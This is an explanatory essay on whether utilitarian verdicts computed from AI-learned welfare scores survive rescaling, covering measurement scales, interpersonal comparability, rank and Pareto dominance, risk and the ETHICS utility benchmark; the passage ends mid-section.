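# Testing Whether Utilitarian Verdicts Survive Rescaling of Learned Welfare Scores

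## Adding up learned welfare scores, and why their scale matters

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one with the greatest total welfare, where everyone's welfare counts equally. A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. An AI system can follow the theory mechanically if it can put a number on how each person would fare. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on the social goals of AI systems, describes a general scheme in which a social welfare function scores every available choice and society adopts the one with the highest score. The utilitarian version adds up the utilities of all members with equal weight. The AI safety textbook section *Social Welfare Functions* suggests that social welfare functions could support the decisions of beneficial AI systems.

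The obvious way to get the numbers is from a trained model. Developers collect human judgments, typically about which of two outcomes is better, and train a neural network whose outputs agree with those judgments. The network's output for one person under one action is that person's welfare score. Suppose action A gives Ana a score of 1 and Ben a score of 9, for a total of 10. Action B gives Ana 4 and Ben 5, for a total of 9. The verdict is the ranking of the two actions by their totals, which puts A first, so the machine picks A.

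Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a working system of this kind at DeepMind, though it predicts agreement, not welfare. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. A large language model drafted 16 candidate consensus statements. A reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers, then predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate. The system chose the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement across the group, which is also the candidate with the highest sum when the group's size is fixed.

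The reward model's training data contained less information than the averaging needs. Participants rated statements from 1 to 7, but Bakker and colleagues trained the model on pairwise comparisons derived from each person's ratings of six statements. A 7 over a 1 therefore counted as the same win as a 5 over a 4. They stated that they assumed, "for simplicity", that preferences are "cardinal and comparable between participants".

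### Order and size

Ordinal information is only about which of two scores is higher, while cardinal information is about the size of the differences between scores. The psychologist S. S. Stevens based his classification of measurement scales on distinctions of this kind. His standard example of an ordinal scale, in Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, is the hardness of minerals, where any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. Temperature scales also contain cardinal information. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but a formula of the form *x'* = *ax* + *b* converts one into the other, and equal steps on one scale remain equal on the other.

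Comparing averages requires more than the order of the values. Suppose one town has days at 10 °C and 30 °C, and another has days at 18 °C and 20 °C. The first town is warmer on average, by 20 to 19. It is still warmer in Fahrenheit, where the averages are 68 and 66.2. If the thermometers had recorded only the order of the four days, nobody could tell which town was warmer on average. Stevens concluded that means are, strictly speaking, improper on ordinal scales, which record only order, but he did not want to outlaw them. He observed that psychologists averaged ordinal data all the time, often with fruitful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are.

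A rescaling, also called a monotone transformation, is a strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, square root or exponential, applied to each welfare score before adding. An affine rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number *a* and adds the same constant *b*, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It cannot change a verdict if both actions affect the same number of people, *n*, because each total *T* becomes *aT* + *nb* and the larger total stays larger. It can change the verdict if the numbers of people differ. For example, three people at 2 have a higher total than one person at 5, but subtracting 1 from every score changes the totals from 6 and 5 to 3 and 4.

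Other rescalings can change a verdict even among the same people. In the case of Ana and Ben, taking the logarithm of each score gives action B the higher total. Adding logarithms ranks the actions by the product of the original scores, which is 1 × 9 = 9 for action A and 4 × 5 = 20 for action B. The order of the scores hasn't changed. Ana still does better under B, Ben still does better under A, and Ben still has the higher score under either action. This change in which action has the higher total is called a reversal. The square root is a milder compression, but it also produces a reversal, with totals of 4 for A and about 4.24 for B.

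The function has to be applied to each person's score before the scores are added. Taking the logarithm of the totals compares log 10 with log 9, and A still wins, because an increasing function can't change the order of two totals. *Optimal Voting* (2026) contains a short proof that ranking options by a power mean gives the same result as applying a particular increasing function to each person's utility and then adding. Power means are a family of averages that includes the ordinary mean and the geometric mean, and the function that corresponds to the geometric mean is the logarithm.

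Adding the same constant to every score can change the verdict reached with logarithms. Adding 20 to all four scores leaves the plain sum's verdict unchanged, but the products become 21 × 29 = 609 for action A and 24 × 25 = 600 for action B, so the logarithm no longer reverses that verdict. Any constant above 11 has this effect. Stevens held that logarithms are proper only on ratio scales, which have a true zero, such as length or weight. Learned scores often have no true zero, and some are negative, where the logarithm is undefined. The result of a single test with a logarithm therefore depends partly on where the model's zero happens to fall.

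### What comparisons leave open

If human judgments supply only an ordering, the sizes of the differences in a learned score must come from somewhere else. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no training procedure that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the language model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while a rival does slightly better on two others. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, the first model is far better, which can't be inferred from the wins alone. These trade-offs are between prompts and within one developer's preferences, but trade-offs between people have the same structure, because adding up welfare scores means weighing Ben's loss against Ana's gain.

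In practice, developers usually get sizes from the Bradley-Terry model, which calculates the probability that people prefer one option to another from the difference between their scores. It does this with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Near-unanimous preferences therefore produce large differences. Whitfill and Slocum object that unanimity is a poor guide to importance. Almost everyone prefers answers without obvious spelling mistakes and answers without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would give the two improvements the same size. Whitfill and Slocum also asked annotators how much they would pay for the better of two answers, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Some of that advantage is expected, since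 the first model was trained on the quantity it had to predict, but the result still counts against the idea that comparisons already contain the sizes.

### Comparing one person with another

So far Ana and Ben have shared a scale. A shared rescaling applies the same function to everyone's scores, while a person-specific rescaling applies a different increasing function to each person's. Person-specific rescalings can change a ranking by total score far more easily. If we double Ana's scores and leave Ben's unchanged, action A totals 2 + 9 = 11 and action B totals 8 + 5 = 13. This reversal requires only a change in Ana's unit, not a logarithm. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives an example from game theory in which rescaling one player's utility changes a utilitarian measure of how well the system performs. A measure based on the product of utilities stays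 constant. Similarly, doubling Ana's scores doubles the products for both actions, so B still has the larger product.

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences or welfare into a collective ranking. It has a standard list of assumptions about which comparisons between people are meaningful. The table gives the four that matter most here, in terms of the original scores.

| Level of comparability | A statement that has meaning at this level | Rescalings that lose no information | Is the verdict of a sum safe? |
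|---|---|---|---|
| Order only, no comparison between people | Ana is better off under B than under A | A different increasing function for each person | No |
| Shared order | Ana under B is worse off than Ben under A | The same increasing function for everyone | No |
| Comparable differences | Ben loses more than Ana gains if B replaces A | One positive multiplier for everyone, with a constant that may differ from person to person | Yes |
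| Full comparability | Both of the statements about Ana and Ben together | One positive multiplier and one constant for everyone | Yes |

A utilitarian rule adds up welfare scores, so it requires differences in score to be comparable between people. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, calls this unit comparability. The rule does not require knowing whether Ana is better off than Ben. Adding 100 to Ana's score under both actions raises both totals by 100 and leaves their ranking unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with maximin, which ranks actions by the position of the worst-off person and needs only a shared order. Maximin ranks action B, where the lowest score is 4, above action A, where it is 1, and no shared rescaling can change that.

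The scales at the top of the table provide little information for combining people's welfare. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only the order of each person's preferences can satisfy a few modest conditions, including respect for unanimous preferences and the absence of a dictator. Amartya Sen extended the result to the case where each person has a cardinal scale but the scales can't be compared between people, so measuring each individual's welfare well is not enough to justify adding the scores.

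Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, applied these levels to an AI system that makes social decisions and listed which welfare functions each level permits. They did not settle which level human feedback reaches, which they treated as a philosophical question outside their scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer depends on what welfare is. Comparisons between people are harder to justify if welfare is private experience than if it is having objective goods.

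A learned model's scores may not be comparable between people, which is easy to miss because one network scores everybody and all its outputs look alike. The reward model of Bakker and colleagues learned from pairs of statements rated by the same participant. Adding a constant to every score of one participant would have left the model's fit to those pairs unchanged. It would also leave the ranking of statements by summed score unchanged, because every total would shift by the same amount. But it could change a ranking based on the least satisfied member of the group, which depends on comparing levels between people.

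### The rescaling test

The test takes a few lines of code. It adds up the welfare scores of everyone affected under each of two actions and records which action has the higher total. It then applies the same increasing function to every score, adds them again, and checks whether the same action wins. It repeats this with other increasing functions, some that compress the high scores and some that stretch them. If the winner ever changes, the verdict depends on the choice of scale, but a verdict that holds under every increasing function depends only on the order of the scores.

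The rescaling test combines older ideas. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out Stevens's principle that one should use only statistics that stay the same when one switches between equally good scales, such as inches and centimetres for length. In social choice theory, the same idea is called information invariance. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, define it as the requirement that a ranking stay the same under every transformation the available information allows. They report that utilitarianism fails this requirement under a shared order but meets it under full comparability. Their condition applies to a rule across all possible lists of scores, whereas the rescaling test checks one verdict at a time. A rule that fails their condition can still give particular verdicts that survive rescaling. Economists who study happiness surveys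 have tested published results in much the same way.

Nobody appears to have published this test on an AI system's summed moral scores. The closest experiment is by Bakker and colleagues, who compared statements chosen by the mean, the product (equivalent to adding logarithms) and the minimum of the predicted agreement scores, and asked participants to rate the winners. They expected each rule's choice to do best by that rule's own standard, but none did. They suggest that choosing by the mean already raised the agreement of the least satisfied member, so the rules led to similar outcomes. The lack of a comparison of levels between participants may also have obscured differences between the rules. Their experiment measured how people rated the winners, not whether rescaling the scores changes which statement wins.

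In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted a utility function to each participant's choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems or language-model answers, and combined the functions into a weighted sum. They then refitted the functions with squared terms, so that, for instance, each extra year of life could count for less than the one before. If the curved functions were correct, acting on the straight ones would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of total welfare, depending on the dataset. These small losses are reassuring about the use of straight functions, but they do not show that the verdicts would stay the same if the scores were rescaled, because refitting can change how a person's own options rank and does not stretch or compress finished scores.

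A reversal points to an arbitrary scale only if the scale was arbitrary to begin with. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a study of triage and similar choices, treats utilities as comparable between people and notes that medical ethics often measures them in life-years or survival probabilities. If Ana's and Ben's scores were years of life, action A would save ten years and action B nine, and taking logarithms of the scores would not change those totals. A prioritarian, who holds that a gain in welfare counts for more the worse off its recipient is, might still choose B. What a reversal means in such a case is disputed.

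Surviving a few rescalings is weak evidence that a verdict will survive them all. Squaring Ana's and Ben's scores makes action A win more easily, by 82 to 41, even though taking square roots reversed the verdict. The order of the scores settles a verdict only if the verdict survives every shared rescaling, as it does under a condition called rank dominance. Even then, that order includes comparisons between people, and a model trained only on each person's own comparisons has no evidence about whether Ana's 4 is really below Ben's 5.

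## A three-person choice worked by hand: which verdicts survive every rescaling

Suppose two actions affect three people, Maya, Noor and Omar. Action A gives them welfare scores of 2, 5 and 9, and action B gives them 4, 5 and 6. A wins on the plain sum, by 16 to 15. It also wins on the sum of exponentials, by about 8,259 to 606, because the exponential of Omar's 9 is larger than all the other exponentials combined. B wins on the sum of logarithms, which ranks the actions by the product of their scores, 120 for B and 90 for A.

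Noor has the same score under both actions, so she adds the same amount to both totals under any rescaling and cancels out. If *f* is the rescaling, the total for A minus the total for B is

[*f*(9) − *f*(6)] − [*f*(4) − *f*(2)].

Omar's loss if B replaces A is *f*(9) − *f*(6), and Maya's gain is *f*(4) − *f*(2). On the raw scale, the loss is 3 and the gain is 2. On a log scale, the loss is log(9/6) = log 1.5 and the gain is log(4/2) = log 2, so Maya's gain is larger.

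As with Ana and Ben, the result under the logarithm depends on where the zero is. If we add 10 to every score, A wins, with a product of 12 × 15 × 19 = 3,420 against 14 × 15 × 16 = 3,360 for B. Noor's score is the same under both options, so we can leave her out and add a constant *k* to each remaining score. The product is then (2 + *k*)(9 + *k*) for A and (4 + *k*)(6 + *k*) for B. A's product minus B's is *k* − 6, so A wins whenever *k* is above 6. Far from zero, the logarithm is almost a straight line over the range of the scores, so a log test with a large constant mostly repeats the plain sum. When *k* is just above −2, Maya's score under A is close to zero and pulls the whole product down, however well Omar does.

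### The exact condition

Rank dominance compares two actions' scores after each set is sorted from lowest to highest. One action rank-dominates the other if its score is at least as high at every position and higher at one or more. When both actions affect the same number of people, a verdict survives every shared rescaling if and only if the winning action rank-dominates the losing one.

The proof uses headcounts. An action's headcount at a threshold is the number of people who score at least that much under the action. A rank-dominates B exactly when A's headcount is at least as high as B's at every threshold and higher at some threshold. If A's sorted list is at least as high as B's at every position, then A's list reaches a threshold wherever B's does, so A's headcount is never lower. If B's list is higher at some position, then B's headcount is higher when B's score at that position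 is the threshold. This is because that position and all those above it reach the threshold under B, while that position and all those below it fall short under A.

The headcounts for Maya, Noor and Omar are as follows.

| Threshold | People who reach it under A | People who reach it under B | Difference | Step in the rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | *f*(4) − *f*(2) |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | *f*(5) − *f*(4) |
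| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | *f*(6) − *f*(5) |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | +1 | *f*(9) − *f*(6) |

Everyone scores at least 2, so a person's rescaled score is *f*(2) plus one step for each higher threshold the person reaches. Omar's rescaled score under B, for example, is *f*(6), which equals *f*(2) plus the steps to 4, 5 and 6. The total for A minus the total for B is therefore the sum of all the steps, each multiplied by the difference in headcounts in its row. In this example, that sum is the same formula with two brackets as before.

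A rescaling is strictly increasing, so its steps can have any sizes as long as they are all positive. If none of the headcount differences is negative and at least one is positive, A has the higher total under every rescaling. If any difference is negative, a rescaling with a large enough step at that threshold gives B the higher total. If all the differences are zero, the two lists are identical and the totals tie under every rescaling.

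It also shows how to reverse the verdict. Suppose every score of 4 or more gets a bonus *K* and lower scores stay the same. Three people get the bonus under B and two under A, so the totals become 15 + 3*K* and 16 + 2*K*, and B wins for any *K* above 1. With a bonus of 2, B wins by 21 to 20, and the order of the scores has not changed. In general, the bonus has to start at a threshold that more people reach under the losing action, and any bonus larger than the winner's raw lead is enough. If the sudden jump looks artificial, a steep ramp between 2 and 4 gives the same result.

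With a very large bonus, the sum is little more than a count of the people who reach the threshold. Sufficientarians, who hold that what matters morally is that people have enough, defend roughly this kind of ranking. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) characterizes the headcount ranking by two main requirements: it must not depend on who is who, and an outcome must rank higher when one more person reaches the threshold and nobody else's grade changes. An action that rank-dominates another does at least as well on the headcount wherever the threshold is set.

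### Where the condition comes from

In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1966) defined a relation for two people that he called "more just than". One outcome is more just than another if both people do at least as well in it and at least one does better, or if this holds after the two people swap places in one of the outcomes. He applied the relation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, both get a minor conviction for vagrancy, which is more just than the reduced sentences they get if both confess. But the relation can't rank either of these outcomes against the one in which one suspect goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. Suppes thought this ordering was too weak to support an elaborate theory of action.

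Amartya Sen took up the idea in 1970, and economists now call it the Suppes-Sen grading principle. For any number of people, one list of scores is graded at least as high as another if the first list can be reordered so that it is at least as high as the second in every position.

The sorted version came from the study of incomes. Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, started from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people do not know what position in society they will hold. Rawls's principle suits someone who expects the lowest position, whereas Saposnik considered someone who thinks every position equally likely. He asked when one distribution is at least as good as another at every position. Using an earlier theorem about choice under uncertainty, he proved that this happens exactly when every sum of increasing functions of income ranks the first distribution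 at least as high. The same equivalence holds for all welfare functions that never fall when an income rises and that ignore who receives which income, whether or not they are sums. A rank-dominant action therefore can't lose, though it may tie, if the machine switches from adding scores to multiplying them or to using only the worst-off person's score. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, showed that rank dominance is equivalent to the Suppes-Sen principle.

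### Sorting instead of guessing

The condition gives an algorithm that replaces any number of trial functions:

1. Sort the scores under each action from lowest to highest.
2. Subtract B's sorted list from A's, position by position.
3. If the differences are all zero or positive, with at least one positive, A wins under every shared rescaling. If they are all zero or negative, with at least one negative, B does. If they are all zero, the actions always tie.
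4. If both signs occur, report the positions where the raw winner is behind, and the scores between which a steep step would reverse the verdict.

In the three-person choice, subtracting B's sorted scores from A's gives −2, 0 and +3, from the lowest position to the highest. A wins on the raw total but is behind at the lowest position, so a rescaling that rises steeply enough between 2 and 4 reverses the verdict. An ordinary computer can sort a million scores in about a second or less, so finding the exact answer takes little more time than trying a few guessed rescalings.

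Knowing only that a verdict fails under some rescaling tells us little, however. A is ahead by three points at the top, from 6 to 9, and B by two points at the bottom, from 2 to 4. A therefore wins if a point in the upper range is worth, on average, more than two-thirds of a point in the lower range. The ratio is 0.39 under the logarithm and 0.63 under the square root, so B wins under both, but only narrowly under the square root. Someone who is sure that the true ratio is at least 0.8 can disregard both functions. Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026) use a lower bound of this kind, on the ratios of marginal utilities, to define intermediate forms of dominance.

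A wins if people agree, even without putting numbers on the gains, that Omar gains more by going from 6 to 9 than Maya does by going from 2 to 4. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, builds a general theory on such judgments, some of which may be missing. He extends the Suppes-Sen principle from levels of welfare to gains and losses, and ranks one change above another when its total gain is at least as large under every utility function compatible with the available judgments. If those judgments cover only who is better off than whom, and not the sizes of gains, the rule reduces to rank dominance.

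### A separate scale for each person

Sorting the scores compares one person's score with another's, which is legitimate only if everyone shares a scale. For example, suppose an action C gives Maya 9, Noor 3 and Omar 6. Its sorted scores are 3, 6 and 9, against 2, 5 and 9 for action A, so C rank-dominates A and has the higher total under every shared rescaling. On the original scale, the totals are 18 and 16. But Omar scores higher under A, and doubling his scale alone reverses the verdict, because C then totals 9 + 3 + 12 = 24 and A totals 2 + 5 + 18 = 25.

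We can reverse the verdict in the same way whenever the winning action leaves anyone worse off, by stretching that person's scale until their loss outweighs the others' gains. If the action leaves someone better off and no one worse off, no stretching can reverse the verdict, because no person's contribution to the total ever counts against the winner. So a verdict survives every person-specific rescaling if and only if the winning action meets this condition, which economists call Pareto dominance. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) observe that this ranking arises naturally when welfare increases with each individual's utility but is otherwise unspecified.

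Pareto dominance implies rank dominance, but rank dominance does not imply Pareto dominance, even with two people. Saposnik's 1981 example compares incomes of (5, 3) with incomes of (2, 4). The first pair is higher at both ranks, since 5 exceeds 4 and 3 exceeds 2, but the second person prefers the second pair. Ranking by sorted lists assumes that it makes no difference which person has which score. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) points out that this assumption, the usual anonymity axiom, is too strong if nothing is known about how one person's welfare compares with another's.

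Two of Saposnik's results narrow the gap between the rank and Pareto criteria. The 1983 paper shows that when the attainable distributions are symmetric, a condition he called equal opportunity, no Pareto-optimal distribution is rank-dominated. For instance, if the machine could also reshuffle action C to give Maya 3, Noor 6 and Omar 9, that option would be better than A for Maya and Noor and no worse for Omar. Saposnik (1988), in *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, argued that the criteria also agree when people maximize expected utility without knowing which position they will hold. Neither result helps a machine that knows exactly whom each action harms and has no better option on its list.

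### What a few trial functions miss

The logarithm and the exponential are the obvious functions to try. Both belong to families that run from extreme compression to extreme stretching, and the exponential family is the tidier of the two because it does not depend on the zero. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, study it in the form

*K*ₐ = (1/*a*) log(average of *e*^(*a* × score)).

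Ranking actions by *K*ₐ is equivalent to adding the scores after an exponential rescaling, which stretches them when *a* is positive and compresses them when *a* is negative. As *a* approaches zero, *K*ₐ approaches the ordinary average. As *a* goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score, so only the worst-off person counts. As *a* goes to plus infinity, it approaches the highest score, so only the best-off person counts. Mu and colleagues proved that these measures and their weighted averages are the only ones that respect dominance and add up across independent quantities.

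Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to *K*ₐ, so the ranking doesn't change. The unit still matters, because doubling every score has the same effect on the ranking as doubling *a*. In the original choice, A's lowest, average and highest scores are 2, 5.33 and 9, and B's are 4, 5 and 6. A wins for every value of *a* above about −0.09, and B wins for every value below it. A programmer who tried only *a* = 1 and *a* = 2 would have missed the reversal that appears at *a* = −1.

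If two members of the family disagree, neither action dominates. The converse is false, and it fails for a simple reason: the two ends of the family test the two ends of the list. Consider an action D with scores of 3, 4 and 9 and an action E with 2, 5 and 8. D has the higher total (16 to 15), the higher product (108 to 80), the higher minimum and the higher maximum. But two people reach 5 under E and only one does under D, so neither action rank-dominates. The total for D minus the total for E is

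[*f*(3) − *f*(2)] − [*f*(5) − *f*(4)] + [*f*(9) − *f*(8)].

D wins under any function that only compresses, because the step from 2 to 3 remains at least as large as the step from 4 to 5. D also wins under any function that only stretches, because the step from 8 to 9 remains at least as large as the step from 4 to 5. So no logarithm, root, power or exponential can reverse the verdict, at any strength and with any constant added.

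An S-shaped function can rank E above D, because it is steepest in the middle. The logistic function centred on 4.5 gives D a total of 1.55 and E a total of 1.67. The Bradley-Terry model uses this curve, and a developer who wanted scores between 0 and 1 might well apply it. A set of trial functions with no S-shaped members is therefore a poor test, while including a steep step at every distinct score amounts to running the sorting algorithm more slowly.

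### Allowing only compression

Some people, such as prioritarians, would rule out stretching in advance. That leaves the concave functions, under which each extra point counts for no more than the point before. Because fewer functions remain, it is enough to compare the running totals of the sorted lists (the lowest score, then the sum of the two lowest, and so on), which is a weaker condition than comparing the lists position by position. One action has at least as high a total under every increasing concave function if and only if none of its running totals is lower than the other action's corresponding total. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, trace the result to Tomić in 1949, with an extension by Kakwani and Shorrocks in the 1980s.

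The running totals are 2, 7 and 16 for A, and 4, 9 and 15 for B. B is ahead until Omar's score is added, and then A is. Either option can therefore win even if only compression is allowed, which is consistent with the results for the plain sum and the logarithm. If Omar's score under A were 8 instead of 9, the raw totals would tie at 15, B would never be behind, and no concave function could give A the higher total, though the exponential still would. For D and E, the running totals are 3, 7 and 16 against 2, 7 and 15, so D wins under every compression, although an S-shaped function reverses the verdict.

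The last running total is the plain sum, so an action that loses on the plain sum can't win this comparison. The action that wins on the plain sum passes only if its worst-off people, taken together, do no worse than the other action's. The verdict for A fails at the first running total because Maya's 2 is below B's 4.

### Risky actions

Actions usually have uncertain results. *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) calls the expectation of a sum of utilities a core criterion for evaluating policies under risk. A machine could compute it by averaging each person's possible scores and adding the averages. Adding first would give the same result for the plain sum, but order matters in the rescaling test because the scores must be rescaled before they are averaged.

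When an action is risky, the program should rescale each possible score before averaging. Suppose a risky action R leaves Noor at 5 and Omar at 6, as B does, but gives Maya an even chance of 1 or 8. Her average is 4.5, against a certain 4 under B, so R has the higher total on the original scale. Under the logarithm, the average of log 1 and log 8 is log 2.83, which is less than log 4, so B has the higher total. A program that averaged first would miss this reversal. It would give R scores of 4.5, 5 and 6, which rank-dominate B's 4, 5 and 6, and R would wrongly appear to survive every rescaling.

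When the possible outcomes are equally likely, the remedy is to give each person one entry per outcome. Pivato's framework allows this because it can treat equally probable states of nature in the same way as people. After Noor's and Omar's entries cancel, R has the entries 1 and 8 and B has 4 and 4, so the lists cross. For unequal probabilities, we compare the expected number of people who reach each threshold. The condition is then first-order stochastic dominance, which is standard for choice under risk. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) defines it as having at least as high an expected value for every increasing function, where the function is applied to the outcomes before taking the expectation.

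Pomatto and colleagues also found that noise can create dominance. Whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes the first dominate the second. For example, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 does not dominate doing nothing, but it does when both are combined with a background risk that has a standard deviation of $3,525 and suitably thick tails. Similarly, if a machine attached a very large error of the right shape to every welfare score, the action with the higher expected total could always pass the rescaling test. Passing would then be a poor reason for confidence in the verdict, because it would result from ignorance about everyone's welfare.

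### Unequal numbers of people

The condition assumes that both actions affect the same number of people, since otherwise even an affine rescaling can change the verdict. Two people at 5 beat three people at 3 by 10 to 9, but adding 10 to every score makes the totals 30 and 39. No verdict between groups of different sizes survives every shared rescaling, because adding a large enough constant to every score gives the larger group the higher total, and subtracting a large enough constant gives it to the smaller group.

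Sometimes the numbers of people differ only because a program has left out those whom one action does not affect. Adding them back with the scores they would have anyway solves this. If an action changes who will exist, the problem is real, and Trannoy and Weymark describe two ways to deal with it.

One option is to compare averages. Copying the first group three times and the second group twice gives six people at 5 and six at 3. The people at 5 are all better off than those at 3, so the first group has the higher average under every rescaling. But an average doesn't depend on how many people there are, so a population of any size in which everyone is equally well off ranks below a single person who is very slightly better off.

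The other is to keep totals but choose a critical level, a score at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. We can then add imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller group until the numbers match, without changing the value of the outcome. If the critical level is 3 or more, the two people at 5 and their imaginary companion rank-dominate the three people at 3. If it is lower, the lists cross. Trannoy and Weymark prove their results for concave functions, but adding imaginary people works for any increasing function as long as we also apply the function to the critical level.

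A plain total implicitly sets the critical level at zero. The verdict reversed because adding 10 raised every real person's score but not the critical level. If the critical level also rises from 0 to 10, the totals become 15 + 15 + 10 = 40 and 13 × 3 = 39, and the original verdict stands. A learned model with an arbitrary zero supplies no critical level, so somebody has to choose one. Trannoy and Weymark showed that someone who can only name a range needs to check only its two ends.

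### How often one action dominates

Suppose the scores of *n* people under both actions are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. The chance that one action rank-dominates the other is then 2/(*n* + 1).

The argument comes from the ballot problem, which asks how often one candidate stays ahead throughout the count. We list all 2*n* scores from highest to lowest and label each with its action. Every arrangement of the labels is equally likely. If we read down the list and count each label as a vote for its action, A rank-dominates B exactly when A is never behind.

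We can count the arrangements in which A falls behind by finding the first point where B leads by one and swapping all the labels after it. The result has *n* − 1 As and *n* + 1 Bs. The swap is reversible, because any line with two more Bs than As has a first point where B takes the lead. So the number of arrangements in which A falls behind equals the number of ways to place *n* + 1 Bs in 2*n* places, which is *n*/(*n* + 1) times the number of ways to place *n* Bs. A dominates in the remaining 1/(*n* + 1) of arrangements. B dominates equally often, so one or the other dominates in 2/(*n* + 1) of them. For three people, A dominates in 5 of the 20 arrangements and B in another 5.

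Under the same assumptions, each person is equally likely to be better off with either action, so the chance that one action is better for everyone is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The table compares the two.

| People with different scores | Chance of surviving every shared rescaling | Chance of surviving every person-specific rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2% | practically zero |

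Only people whose scores differ between the options count toward the size of a choice. A policy that changes the scores of three people in a country of 60 million is a three-person choice, because everyone else's scores cancel when the totals are compared.

Near misses are just as common. Hoffman and Manack (2012), in *Enumeration of k-Exceedance Lattice Paths*, compare sorted samples using the Chung-Feller theorem, a result about paths on a grid. For two lists of length *n*, it implies that, by chance alone, the number of positions at which A is ahead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *n*. This is counterintuitive, and it misled Francis Galton. Charles Darwin had given him the heights of 15 cross-fertilized and 15 self-fertilized maize plants. The course notes *Galton and Darwin* recount that Galton sorted both lists, saw that the crossed plants were taller at 13 of the 15 positions,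 and confidently declared that crossed plants would always exceed the others under such conditions. By the Chung-Feller result, one particular side has a 3/16 probability of being ahead at 13 or more of the 15 positions by chance alone. The crossed plants also did not rank-dominate, since the two shortest of them were shorter than their counterparts. Similarly, an action that is ahead at nine of ten positions has not nearly passed the rescaling test.

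Independent draws are only a baseline. An action that raises everybody's score dominates however many people there are, and real choices often lie between that case and a random draw. Learned scores also contain errors, so a tiny crossing may be due to chance in training. Beach and Davidson (2025) provide statistical tests for the same problem with incomes, including one for rank dominance, and illustrate them with Canadian census data. Their tests compare the average incomes of successive slices of the sorted population, accounting for sampling error. A similar test on welfare scores would need an estimate of how much each score varies when the model is retrained on fresh judgments.

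## The ETHICS utility model: what training on pairwise rankings fixes

The clearest published example of a learned welfare scorer is in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that tests language models on five areas of ethics. For the utilitarianism part, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to take a short description of a person's situation and output one number for how pleasant it is for that person. They called this welfare score a utility.

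Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the training scenarios and ranked their own by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, the narrator eats either a sour apple or a laundry detergent pod. Seven other workers then re-ranked each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which a majority agreed, so up to three of the seven could have dissented. About 23,000 pairs remained.

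A model's accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the more pleasant scenario the higher score, so random guessing would get about 50%. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, reached 81.9% on the ordinary test and 67.4% on a harder one of examples that two smaller models tended to get wrong. RoBERTa-large reached 79.5% and 62.9%. GPT-3, a much larger model that the researchers prompted with a few examples instead of fine-tuning, reached 73.7% and 64.8%.

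Later results vary with the method. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) reports 73.9% for an OpenAI model that only converts text into lists of numbers, from which a simple classifier picks out the direction of higher utility. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a language model with no examples in its prompt gets about 70%. GPT-4o got 93.4% on the utilitarianism questions in *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes an experiment that uses the original pairs to find the parts of a language model involved in utilitarian reasoning, by asking the model which of two situations is more pleasant. Direct answers to that question rank the situations without scoring them, so better answers don't help a machine that has to add welfare scores.

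### A sum in theory, an order in practice

Hendrycks and colleagues explain utilitarianism to computer scientists as maximizing the expected sum of everyone's utility, but they train and grade their models only on how scenarios rank. They give two reasons for not collecting numerical ratings: utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, and a coarse rating scale would make similar scenarios hard to separate.

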